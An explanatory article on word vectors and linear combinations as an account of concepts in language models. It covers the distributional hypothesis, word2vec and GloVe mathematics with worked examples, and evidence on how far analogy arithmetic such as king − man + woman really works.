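# Word Embeddings and Linear Combinations of Vectors as an Account of Concepts in Language Models

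## What are word vectors, and what is claimed about concepts?

A word vector, or word embedding, is a list of numbers that represents a word in a computer model. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first turn every word they receive into such a list. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, several hundred numbers fix a point in a space with several hundred dimensions, where distances and angles can still be computed. Words with related meanings tend to lie close together in these spaces, and many qualities, such as hot versus cold or male versus female, seem to correspond to directions. In the best-known example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Results like this have led some researchers to think that a model's concepts are vectors, and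 that complicated concepts are sums of simpler ones. Researchers disagree about how far this is true.

### The company words keep

The numbers in a word vector come from text, using what linguists call the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the standard textbook of the field, gives the example of a reader who does not know the word "difficult". The reader sees it in sentences about steep hills and about decisions, remembers seeing "hard" in similar sentences, and guesses that the two words mean much the same.

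The idea predates the computers that made it useful. In *Distributional Structure*, the American linguist Harris (1954) defined a word's distribution as the sum of all its environments, and argued that "difference of meaning correlates with difference of distribution". His example was "oculist". "Eye-doctor" can replace it in almost any sentence, except those about the words themselves ("an oculist is just an eye-doctor under a fancier name"). "Lawyer" fits some of the same sentences but not the ones about eye examinations, so it differs more in meaning. The comparison depends on whether two words can fill the same place in a sentence. "Cow" and "milk" often appear side by side, but one can rarely replace the other.

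The British linguist J. R. Firth was interested in which words appear side by side. In *Studies in Linguistic Analysis* (1957), he observed that part of the meaning of "cows" lies in its use in sentences such as "cows give milk", where the words "lionesses" and "tigresses" do not appear. His line "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" became the field's slogan.

Textbooks usually cite Harris and Firth together, but Brunila and LaViolette (2022), in *What company do words keep?*, found on a close reading that the two linguists had quite different theories. Harris wanted to describe language through its internal patterns, without relying on meaning or history. Firth thought the words around a word gave only one layer of its meaning, and that a full account had to cover the situation, including who was speaking, to whom, and what objects were around them. A model that learns from text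 alone has the kind of evidence Harris used, but it has the situational evidence Firth wanted only where people have written it down.

Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, traces the idea of a space of meanings to the psychologist Charles Osgood and colleagues, who in 1957 proposed treating meanings as points. Neither linguist described such a space. Digitized text and faster computers later allowed programs to place words in it automatically.

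### Vector arithmetic in two dimensions

Real word vectors have dozens to thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. This example uses three invented vectors: hot = (7, 1), warm = (6, 3) and cold = (3, 4).

The length of a vector follows from the Pythagorean theorem. For cold it is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and for hot it is √50, or about 7.07. The dot product of two vectors multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results, so hot · cold = 7×3 + 1×4 = 25. For vectors of given lengths, it is largest when they point the same way and zero when they are at a right angle. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, points out that the dot product is flawed as a measure of similarity because it favors long vectors. Cosine similarity corrects this by dividing the dot product by both lengths. For hot and cold that gives 25 / (7.07 × 5), or about 0.71, on a scale where 1 means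 the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. The distributional idea implies a fairly high value even for these opposites, because both words appear in sentences about soup, baths and the weather.

To get at what separates them, subtract. The offset hot − cold is (4, −3), which has length 5. Dividing it by its length leaves (0.8, −0.6), a vector of length 1 that records a direction and nothing else. The projection of a word onto this direction is its dot product with that vector, and it measures how far the word reaches along the line from cold to hot:

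- cold: 0.8×3 − 0.6×4 = 0
- warm: 0.8×6 − 0.6×3 = 3
- hot: 0.8×7 − 0.6×1 = 5

The order is correct, even though "warm" was not used to choose the direction. The temperature direction is diagonal in this example, so neither of a vector's two numbers represents temperature by itself.

A linear combination multiplies each of several vectors by a number and adds the results. For instance, 0.6×hot + 0.6×cold = (4.2 + 1.8, 0.6 + 2.4) = (6, 3), which is the vector for warm. This doesn't necessarily mean that the concept of warmth is made of equal parts hot and cold, because the vectors for hot and cold form a basis, which means that every two-dimensional vector can be written as a linear combination of them.

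### Two senses of "basis"

In mathematics, a basis of a space is a set of independent vectors whose linear combinations reach every point in the space. Independent means that none of the vectors is a linear combination of the others. A basis has as many vectors as the space has dimensions. Hot and cold form a basis of the plane, so warm, like every other vector in the plane, must be a linear combination of them. If piano lies at (−1, 7), then piano = 2×cold − hot, but this doesn't show that the concept of a piano is made up of hot and cold. In a space of 300 dimensions, any 300 independent word vectors can be combined to reproduce every other word vector exactly. The fact that a concept's vector can be written as a sum of other vectors is therefore not, by itself, evidence about the concept.

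People who write about language models often use "basis" more loosely, to mean a set of elementary concepts from which a model builds the rest. These elementary concepts may well outnumber the dimensions, and researchers use the term "superposition" for the way a model might fit them all in. A set that large cannot be a basis in the strict sense, because its members cannot all be linearly independent, so the same vector can be written as many different combinations of them. The loose sense is useful only if there is some further reason to prefer one combination, for example that it uses only a few elementary concepts, or that the same ones appear wherever the concept they make up does.

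### From a word to a prediction

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, while tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein splits into 27 tokens.

A modern language model looks up a vector for each token in its input table, which Boleda describes as in effect the model's lexicon. The vector is static, meaning it is the same in every sentence. Word2vec, a 2013 program that did much to popularize word vectors, also produces one static vector per word. The weakness of static vectors is that a word like "mouse" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the computer accessory.

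After the lookup, the vector passes through a stack of layers. In the transformer, the standard design for large language models, each layer adds something to the vector rather than replacing it. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2025) depict this as a stream running upward from each token. Within a layer, attention can carry information from one token's stream to another's, and the feedforward network processes each token separately. The hidden state is the running total at one position after a given layer. The word "mouse" starts with the same static vector in "The cat chased the mouse" and "she plugged in the mouse" but ends with different hidden states. These models process text from left to right, so the difference can come only from the earlier words. In "the mouse broke", the verb cannot change the hidden state at "mouse", though it can shape the states that follow.

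At the top of the stack the model needs a prediction, and here the dot product returns. A second table holds an unembedding vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the score of each candidate is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the last hidden state. A function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole step in one line,

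Pr(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)),

where x is the text so far, λ(x) the final hidden state, y a possible next token and γ(y) its unembedding vector.

Jurafsky and Martin give the example of the text "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Under softmax, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between the two scores. "All" is a third more probable than "the", so its score is higher by about 0.29. Adding a vector v to the final hidden state changes each candidate's score by the dot product of v with that candidate's unembedding vector. If v raises the score of "the" by 0.29 more than the score of "all", the two words become about equally likely. A direction at this point in the model therefore has a definite meaning, in that it raises the scores of some words relative to others.

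That holds only for the final hidden state. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) warn that researchers often use results proved for the last layer to justify claims about the middle layers, where later layers still have to process any added vector.

Researchers can use two tools to look for concepts at any layer. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property, such as the language of a text, from the hidden states. Steering adds a vector to a model's hidden states or word vectors to change what the model does.

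### Three claims about concepts

People who say that concepts are vectors may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most modest claim, that words have meaningful positions, is largely undisputed. In a sample of 569 nouns that Boleda plots, people, animals and foods occupy different regions, and within the foods mayonnaise, ketchup and mustard are closer to one another than to jam or syrup. Distances between vectors also match human judgments, for example that "cord" is similar to "string" and not to "smile". These findings concern only which words are near each other, and would hold even if no direction in the space meant anything.

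A stronger claim is that qualities are directions. For example, the same direction would lead from cold to hot for many words, not just for the pair used to find it. The linear representation hypothesis applies this claim to neural networks. It holds that models represent features, the properties of an input that their vectors carry, as directions. The evidence listed in *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) includes offsets that match across word pairs, such as men minus women and king minus queen, and linear probes that recover a concept's value. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the hypothesis's name in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

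Papers differ in what they mean by the linear representation hypothesis. In a strong version, every feature that a network uses is a direction, so a single clear counterexample refutes it. In a weak version, only some features are directions. Lee and colleagues complain that this version can hardly be refuted, since its defenders can always reply that it never covered the feature in question. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations count as the same.

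The most ambitious claim is that richer concepts are linear combinations of simpler ones. On this view, the vector for "queen" is roughly royalty plus femaleness, and a phrase or even a sentence has a vector that can be reached by adding up the vectors for its parts. This claim could be false even if individual concepts have directions. A space might have a direction that ranks every word correctly by temperature, while the sum of the vectors for "cold" and "soup" is far from the vector for any cold soup.

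### Four tests

Lee and colleagues argue that this question can be answered only for a specific model, place in the model, feature and set of data. Once those are chosen, there are four things to find out.

One question is whether the concept can be read from the vector. Lee and colleagues count a feature as readable if some linear function of the hidden state (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. A successful linear probe meets that standard.

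Another question is whether the model uses the information the probe detects. The hidden state for a text about falling snow may contain information from which a probe can infer coldness, simply because snow and cold go together, even if nothing later in the computation depends on that information. Probing cannot settle this, but an intervention such as steering can. It changes the hidden state along the supposed direction to test whether the output changes as it would if the concept itself had been different.

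A direction may also change meaning from one context to another. Lee and colleagues give the example of gender. Park and colleagues studied it through pairs of nouns, asking whether "king" can be turned into "queen", whereas Templeton and colleagues studied gender bias in sentences, such as one that begins by mentioning a nurse. Success with the nouns does not show that the same vector would work on the sentence about the nurse.

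The ambitious claim depends on the last test, which is whether combinations behave as the combined concept should. If cold plus soup is the concept of cold soup, the sum should lie near gazpacho, and putting it into the model should have the same effects as the phrase "cold soup". Some agreement is easy to get, so the choice of baseline matters. Guo and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues describe, used attributes such as gender, age and occupation. Their baseline was the same vectors with the attributes randomly shuffled among them. The real pairings added up better than the shuffled ones, which rules out chance but doesn't show how much of a combined concept the sum captures.

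## How does text determine where a word is placed?

Word2vec starts by giving every word a vector of random numbers, so at first "ice" is no closer to "snow" than to "parliament". Training on text then moves the vectors, and how often each pair of words occurs close together determines where they end up. For a close approximation of word2vec, researchers can now calculate the final positions directly from those counts.

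### Real pairs and fake pairs

*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) described skip-gram with negative sampling, the version of word2vec that most later theory deals with. The program slides a window along the text and pairs each word with its neighbors. In "snow and ice covered the road", a window of two words on each side pairs "ice" with "snow", "and", "covered" and "the". Each word has two vectors, a word vector used when it is at the center of the window and a context vector used when it is a neighbor. People usually keep only the word vectors after training.

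The original goal of skip-gram was to predict a word's neighbors with a softmax, which requires a score for every word in the vocabulary at every step. With vocabularies of a hundred thousand to ten million words, that is too slow. Negative sampling replaces prediction with an easier task, telling real pairs from fake ones. For each real pair, the program draws k random "noise" words and pairs them with the same center word. It then takes the dot product of the two vectors in each pair and puts it through the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Here it is the probability that the pair is real. If w is the word vector, c the context vector of the real neighbor and n₁ to nₖ the context vectors of the noise words, training tries to increase

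log σ(w · c) + log σ(−w · n₁) + … + log σ(−w · nₖ).

The first term rises as the dot product of w and c grows, and the other terms rise as the dot products with the noise words fall. Mikolov and colleagues recommended 5 to 20 noise words per real pair for small collections of text and 2 to 5 for large ones.

Seeing "France" near "Paris" is more informative than seeing it near "the", because almost every word occurs near "the". The program therefore discards each occurrence of a word with probability 1 − √(t/f), where f is the word's frequency and t is typically about 0.00001. A word that makes up 5 percent of the text loses about 99 percent of its occurrences. The program also limits how often common words are used as noise, by drawing noise words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4. A word 10,000 times as common as another is then drawn only 1,000 times as often.

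### One update

*word2vec Parameter Learning Explained* (2014) derives the rule for a single training step. Each context vector c in the step, real or noise, changes to

c − η (σ(w · c) − t) w,

where t is 1 for the real neighbor and 0 for a noise word, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The bracket is the error, the gap between the predicted probability and the right answer. The word vector w changes by the same rule with the roles reversed, adding up the contributions of all the context vectors in the step.

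Suppose that the word vector of "ice" is (2, 1), that the real neighbor "cold" has the context vector (−1, 2), and that the single noise word, "tax", has the context vector (1, −2). Both dot products are 0, so the program gives each pair a probability of 0.5 of being real. With η = 0.1, the step moves half a tenth of one vector onto another:

- cold: (−1, 2) + 0.05 × (2, 1) = (−0.9, 2.05)
- tax: (1, −2) − 0.05 × (2, 1) = (0.9, −2.05)
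- ice: (2, 1) + 0.05 × (−1, 2) − 0.05 × (1, −2) = (1.9, 1.2)

The dot product of "ice" and "cold" is now 0.75, which corresponds to a probability of 0.68, and the probability for "tax" has dropped to 0.32. All other vectors are unchanged. The news articles that Mikolov and colleagues used had a vocabulary of 692,000 words, so each step changes a tiny fraction of the vectors.

"Ice" and "snow" become similar because "cold", "winter" and "melt" are neighbors of both, so the updates pull both word vectors toward the same context vectors. This step never compares the two words directly. Training on Firth's kind of evidence, words side by side, thus produces Harris's kind of similarity. This explanation is intuitive and widely accepted, but Levy and Goldberg (2014) knew of no formal proof that the method gives similar words similar vectors when they analyzed it in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit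 Matrix Factorization*.

### What the updates add up to

Levy and Goldberg proved what the dot product of a word vector and a context vector converges to, given enough dimensions. Suppose "ice" and "cold" occur together 160 times in a text, but would occur together 100 times by chance, given their separate frequencies. With one noise word per real pair, and noise words drawn in proportion to their frequency, the training data contains about 160 real copies of the pair and 100 fake ones. The best probability the program can assign that a copy is real is therefore 160/260, or 0.62. The logistic function gives that value when the dot product is log(160/100) = 0.47 (all logarithms here are natural).

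The number 0.47 is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the pair, defined as

PMI(w, c) = log [ P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ],

where P(w, c) is the probability of finding the two words together and P(w) P(c) is what that probability would be if they occurred independently. PMI is zero for a pair that occurs exactly as often as chance predicts, positive for pairs that attract each other and negative for pairs that avoid each other. With k noise words, there are k times as many fakes, and the best dot product becomes PMI − log k. For k = 5 in the example, that is 0.47 − 1.61 = −1.14.

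The shifted PMI of every pair of words can be arranged in a table with a row for each word and a column for each context word. Without building this table, Word2vec learns a vector for each row and each column, and the dot product of a row's vector with a column's vector should equal the number in their cell. This is called factorizing the matrix, because it treats the table as the product of two narrower ones.

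The vectors can reproduce the table exactly only if they are long enough, and in practice they never are. The vocabulary in Levy and Goldberg's experiments had 189,533 words, so the table had about 36 billion cells. Vectors of 500 dimensions hold about 190 million numbers in total, so they must compress the table by a factor of about 190. Depending on the settings, the trained vectors missed the best possible value of the objective by 6 to 39 percent.

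Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, a rival to word2vec, counted first and trained afterward. If Xᵢⱼ is the number of times that word j occurs near word i, GloVe minimizes the sum over all pairs of

f(Xᵢⱼ) × (wᵢ · cⱼ + bᵢ + b′ⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)².

The numbers bᵢ and b′ⱼ, one for each word in each role, can account for how common the words are, which leaves the dot product to represent something close to PMI. The weight f is zero for pairs that never occur together, grows as the 3/4 power of the count, and stays at 1 for counts of 100 or more. Pennington and colleagues based the model on ratios of probabilities because these distinguish words better than the probabilities themselves. In a text of 6 billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. The ratio was closer to 1 for "water" (1.36), which goes with both,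 and for "fashion" (0.96), which goes with neither. GloVe matches logarithms, and the logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so the offset ice − steam has to have a large positive dot product with "solid", a strongly negative one with "gas", and one near zero with "fashion".

### A formula for the vectors

A table can be compressed in many ways, and Levy and Goldberg did not establish which one word2vec arrives at. The compression with the smallest total squared error is a bad guess. PMI goes to minus infinity for pairs of words that never occur together, so this method uses most of its capacity on pairs about which the text contains almost no information.

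Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, filled the gap for a slightly simplified word2vec. They gave each word a single vector for both roles, replaced the logarithms in the objective with a polynomial that is nearly equal to them when the dot products are small, and weighted the pairs so that common ones do not dominate. The target of training is then a table M* with the entries

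M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − Pᵢ Pⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + Pᵢ Pⱼ).

This is the difference between how often two words occur together and how often chance would bring them together, divided by the average of the two. It is very close to PMI for pairs not far from chance, but it never goes below −2 or above 2, so pairs that never meet do no damage. The vectors that best reproduce this table have an exact formula. The vector of word i is

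wᵢ = (√λ₁ φ₁(i), √λ₂ φ₂(i), …, √λ_d φ_d(i)),

where d is the number of dimensions, φ₁ to φ_d are the leading eigenvectors of M*, and λ₁ to λ_d are their eigenvalues.

An eigenvector of such a table is a pattern of scores, one for each word. Suppose we give each word a new score by multiplying every word's score by its table entry with that word and adding up the results. If this multiplies all the scores by the same number, the pattern is an eigenvector and the number is its eigenvalue. A large positive eigenvalue means that words with scores of the same sign tend to occur together and words with opposite signs tend not to. The leading eigenvectors have the largest eigenvalues, so they are the strongest such patterns in the text.

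### Ice, snow, fire and oven

An invented language of four words shows the formula at work. The words are equally frequent. Two words of like temperature occur together 1.6 times as often as chance predicts, and so does each word with itself. Any other pair occurs together 0.4 times as often as chance predicts. The logarithm of 1.6 is 0.47 and the logarithm of 0.4 is −0.92, so the PMI table is:

| | ice | snow | fire | oven |
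|---|---|---|---|---|
| ice | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| snow | 0.47 | 0.47 | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| fire | −0.92 | −0.92 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| oven | −0.92 | −0.92 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

For the pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1), the new score of "ice" is 0.470 + 0.470 + 0.916 + 0.916, or 2.77. The last two terms are positive because each is the product of two negative numbers. "Snow" also gets 2.77, while "fire" and "oven" get −2.77. The result is the original pattern multiplied by 2.77, so the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.77. The pattern (1, 0, 0, 0) is not an eigenvector, because it becomes (0.47, 0.47, −0.92, −0.92), which is not a multiple of it.

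The formula requires an eigenvector of length 1, so its entries are +½ and −½. Multiplying them by √2.77, or 1.66, puts "ice" and "snow" at +0.83 and "fire" and "oven" at −0.83. (With M* in place of PMI, the eigenvalue is 2.64 and the positions are +0.81 and −0.81.) The words now lie along an axis from cold to hot, although the calculation used only the counts and the language does not contain the words "cold" and "hot".

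Whoever interprets the axis has to supply its label, and these four words fit more than one. Since ice and snow are found outdoors and ovens indoors, "outdoor–indoor" would fit equally well. The sign is also arbitrary, because (−1, −1, +1, +1) is an equally good eigenvector.

One coordinate also doesn't reproduce the table exactly. It gives a dot product of 0.69 for "ice" and "snow" and −0.69 for "ice" and "fire", where the table has 0.47 and −0.92. The error comes from the pattern (+1, +1, +1, +1), whose eigenvalue is −0.89. A negative number has no real square root, so no vectors of this kind can represent that pattern. The two remaining eigenvectors, which would separate "ice" from "snow" and "fire" from "oven", have eigenvalues of zero. The words in each pair occur in identical contexts, so they get identical vectors.

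### From four words to Wikipedia

Karkada and colleagues tested their formula on the 10,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, using 2 billion words of text and 200-dimensional vectors. On a standard set of analogy questions, word2vec answered 68.0 percent correctly. Vectors computed directly from the eigenvectors of M*, with no gradual training, scored 66.3 percent, while the least-squares compression of the PMI table scored 8.4 percent. The formula therefore describes word2vec well, at least at this modest scale.

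The leading directions correspond to encyclopedia topics. The words nearest to the first are personal names such as "jones" and "scott", those nearest to the second include "government" and "council", and those nearest to the third include "located" and "adjacent". Words near a direction ranked around tenth include "combat", "enemy" and "artillery". By the hundredth, the nearest words are "doctor", "bar", "lives", "disc" and "oregon", which have no obvious theme. The model learns these directions roughly one at a time, starting with those with the largest eigenvalues. A model with few dimensions therefore learns the same leading directions as a larger one but lacks the later ones.

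These eigenvectors form a basis, with each at right angles to the others, and the text determines which of the countless possible bases it is. They aren't a list of elementary concepts, because the later ones are hard to interpret and a familiar quality need not match any single one. Karkada and colleagues found that the typical offset between verb forms such as "went" and "going" is spread over a handful of leading eigenvectors, many of them related to history or change over time. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) uses the eigenvectors of a similar table to explain why such offsets match across word pairs. The individual coordinates of a trained vector mean even less, because the training objective depends only on dot products, which stay the same when the whole space is rotated. So in a trained model, the axis from ice to fire usually wouldn't line up with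 any single coordinate.

### What changes in a language model

A language model's input table also starts out random, but its training goal is to predict the next token from everything before it. Training adjusts the static vectors in the table by passing the prediction error back through all the layers. "Ice" and "cold" no longer need a high dot product just because they occur together, since the layers above the table can transform a vector in almost any way before it affects a prediction. Word order also matters, unlike in word2vec's pairs. Above the input table, the hidden state at "ice" also depends on the earlier words in the text.

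There is no comparable formula for a complete transformer, but there is some theory for simpler cases. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) analyzed a simplified model of next-token training and found that concepts emerge there too as principal components of the text's statistics. The principal components of a set of vectors are the directions along which the vectors spread out most. In the word2vec formula, they correspond to the leading eigenvectors. For real language models, the evidence comes from comparing the arrangement of their vectors with what pair counts predict.

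In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) made this comparison for words that form a hierarchy. In one example, organism divides into plant and animal, plant into flower and tree, and animal into bird and fish. Using WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of which others, they found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance in the tree. They predicted the leading eigenvectors from that curve alone. The first should be about the same for all seven words, the second should have opposite signs for plants and animals, and the next two should separate flower from tree and bird from fish. This is the same arithmetic as for ice and fire, applied to finer distinctions. Both word2vec vectors and the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, showed this pattern. Other researchers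 had explained such an arrangement by what it lets a model do, such as change a bird into a fish while keeping it an animal. Nava and Wyart argue that pair counts are enough to produce the arrangement, without assuming a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

Unembedding vectors are the easiest case, since each token has only one, whatever the context. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, looked at the internal representations of language models as well. They assumed that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, and that for US states it depends only on the distance between them on the map. The predicted arrangements matched both word vectors from Wikipedia and the representations inside language models closely for months and years, and more loosely for the states. (For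 months, the predicted shape is a circle.)

A match of this kind does not prove that pair counts are the cause, and one experiment shows that the counts between months are not needed to put the months in order. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences of one month with another from the Wikipedia table and recomputed the word vectors in 1,000 dimensions. The months still fell into the right order around the circle, because their co-occurrences with other words contained the same information. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" occurs more with "August". A word's position thus depends on its relations with a large part of the vocabulary, and editing a few cells of the table hardly moves it. However, Karkada and colleagues tested only word vectors and did not train a language model on altered text.

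Pair counts do not separate a word's different meanings. "May", like "mouse", has a single static vector for two meanings, the month and a common verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they plotted the circle of months from the altered table. When the surrounding text in a language model made clear which "May" was meant, the arrangement of the months became more and more circular from layer to layer. The later layers used context that pair counts leave out to move the months closer to the circle that pair counts predict. The theory does not yet explain how they do this.

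## Can analogies be solved by adding and subtracting word vectors?

The vector sum king − man + woman equals the vector for "queen" if the four words' vectors form a parallelogram. In tests on many thousands of analogies, this kind of arithmetic works well for a few kinds of relation and badly for most others, and the standard test makes it look more successful than it is.

### The procedure and the 2013 test

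An analogy question has the form "a is to b as c is to what?", for example "big is to biggest as small is to what?". The program computes the vector b − a + c, in this case biggest − big + small. It ranks every word in the vocabulary by cosine similarity to that vector, discards the three input words, and answers with the top word that remains, ideally "smallest". In other words, the answer is the word x, other than a, b and c, with the highest value of

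cos(x, b − a + c).

Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig introduced the method in 2013, along with the king and queen example. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced a set of 19,544 questions that became known as the Google analogy test. It has 8,869 questions about meaning, such as matching capitals to countries, and 10,675 about grammar, such as forming plurals. Only the exact word counts as correct, so guessing from a large vocabulary would score almost nothing. The paper's best skip-gram vectors scored 65.6 percent, while the best of the older public vectors in its comparison scored 24.6 percent. Some of the mistakes were reasonable. Given the pair Japan and sushi, the program correctly matched Germany with bratwurst but matched France with tapas.

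The test is less varied than its size suggests, because Mikolov and colleagues built the questions by combining word pairs with one another. A list of 68 American cities and their states produced about 2,500 questions. *SubGram* (2018) found only 313 distinct pairs in all 10,675 grammar questions.

### Which relations work

In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) pointed out that two categories about capitals make up 57 percent of the Google questions about meaning. They built a broader test, BATS, with 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. The GloVe vectors they trained scored 80.4 percent on the Google test, compared with the roughly 75 percent that Pennington and colleagues had reported for GloVe. The same vectors scored 28.5 percent on BATS, so the drop came entirely from the choice of questions.

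Inflections, the grammatical forms of a word, are the easiest. A second set of vectors, which Gladkova and colleagues computed from word counts, got 71 percent on regular plurals and 61 percent on comparatives such as "stronger". It also did well on capital cities, at 77 percent. But accuracy was 3 percent for animals and their sounds (dog and bark), 2 percent for animals and their young (cat and kitten), and zero for animals and their shelters (fox and den). Synonyms such as "sofa" and "couch" reached only 16 percent, even though word vectors are good at finding similar words. A word's near neighbors include many words that aren't synonyms, and there is no obvious reason why the step from "sofa" to "couch" should resemble the step from "car" to "automobile".

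Forming new words with prefixes and suffixes was also hard, even though the rules are simple. In *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using ten example pairs. Only "apply" and "reapply" gave the right answer. "Acquire" and "reacquire" gave "fiancée", "tell" and "retell" gave "betrothed", and "adjust" and "readjust" gave "marrying". They argue that better training text would not fully solve this, because "retell" differs from "tell" in more than the repetition of an action, and these other differences vary from verb to verb.

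### When the answer is one of the questions' own words

The results depend heavily on discarding the input words, a step Mikolov and colleagues mention only in parentheses. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested the method without this step. The word closest to b − a + c was c in 93 percent of cases and b in another 5 percent. So "king" plus the offset from "man" to "woman" typically remains closest to "king".

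An invented example shows how the discarding rule can turn this failure into a success. Let dog = (5, 1), dogs = (5, 2), cat = (1, 5) and cats = (2, 5). The offsets dogs − dog = (0, 1) and cats − cat = (1, 0) are at a right angle, so there is no common direction for the plural. The sum dogs − dog + cat is (1, 6), which has a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 with "cat", 0.98 with "cats" and 0.52 with "dogs". The program discards "cat" and gives the correct answer, "cats", simply because "cats" is close to "cat".

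Linzen measured how much of the real scores came from nearness. Choosing the nearest neighbor of c, with no arithmetic, solved 70 percent of the plural questions. Even subtracting the offset instead of adding it solved 45 percent. Plurals are an extreme case, though. Over the whole Google test, the full method scored 60 percent and the nearest neighbor 24 percent, so the arithmetic did contribute.

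Reversing the questions also changed the results, although an offset that leads from cities to states should lead back when its sign is changed. Accuracy fell from 69 to 17 percent when Linzen asked for the city instead of the state, partly because a state has many cities. But it also fell from 90 to 53 percent for common capitals and their countries, where each country is paired with one capital.

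Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated the experiment with Google's published word2vec vectors. Accuracy on the Google test fell from 74 to 21 percent when the input words were allowed as answers. They illustrate the typical error with a famous analogy, which becomes "man is to king as woman is to king".

Nissim and colleagues were mainly concerned with well-known claims about prejudice in word vectors. For the question "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?", the standard program returns "homemaker". It could not have returned "computer programmer", because it excludes input words from its answers. When Nissim and colleagues lifted this restriction, it did return that phrase. This doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased, since without the restriction the program returns an input word for most questions. They accept that word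 vectors contain human biases, but they think that analogies are a poor way to measure them.

### Why the sum stays close to an input word

Rogers and colleagues thought that the offset was usually too small to move c to another word. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, found that this can't be the reason, because offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves. The problem is their direction. If all word vectors have length 1, the ranking of a candidate x depends on

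c · x + (b − a) · (x − c) + (b − a) · c.

The first term measures how close the candidate is to c. The second measures how well the offset from c to the candidate matches the example offset, and is the only term that tests the analogy. The third is the same for every candidate. When the candidate is c itself, the first term has its maximum value of 1 and the second is zero. The correct answer d can therefore beat c only if

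(b − a) · (d − c) > 1 − cos(c, d).

For the arithmetic to work without the discarding rule, two equally long offsets must be less than 60 degrees apart, which means a cosine similarity above 0.5. In Google's word2vec vectors, Fournier and colleagues found an average of 0.30 for inflections and less for other types of relation. The offsets tend to point the same way, but not closely enough to meet this condition.

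### A fairer test of the offsets

Linzen acknowledges that a person solving an analogy would also rule out the input words. The regularities could still exist even if the test is flawed, so Fournier and colleagues compared the offsets directly, without using them to find a word.

A high cosine similarity between offsets is not enough, because it can arise without any correct pairing. Suppose that all countries are in one region of the space and all capitals in another. Every offset from a country to a capital then points roughly the same way, including the one from France to Beijing. To rule this out, Fournier and colleagues shuffled the capitals among the countries and checked whether the true offsets were more parallel than the shuffled ones. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that a randomly chosen similarity between two true offsets is higher than one between two shuffled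 offsets. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their results for Google's word2vec vectors on BATS were:

| Type of relation | Standard test | Input words allowed | Average cosine between offsets | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (student, students) | 68.6% | 9.9% | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Word formation (able, unable) | 15.8% | 0.5% | 0.16 | 0.68 |
| World knowledge (Athens, Greece) | 19.8% | 20.3% | 0.20 | 0.56 |
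| Word meaning (sofa, couch) | 6.3% | 0.6% | 0.03 | 0.54 |

(World knowledge doesn't drop in the second column because BATS includes questions such as "snow is to white as sugar is to what?", where an input word is the correct answer.)

Inflections thus have a real common direction, but the standard test detects it partly for the wrong reasons. For world knowledge, most of the apparent regularity comes from the regions that the two groups of words occupy. The average cosine between offsets was 0.20 for the true pairs and 0.17 after the pairs were shuffled. The offsets therefore encode the difference between countries and capitals much better than which capital belongs to which country.

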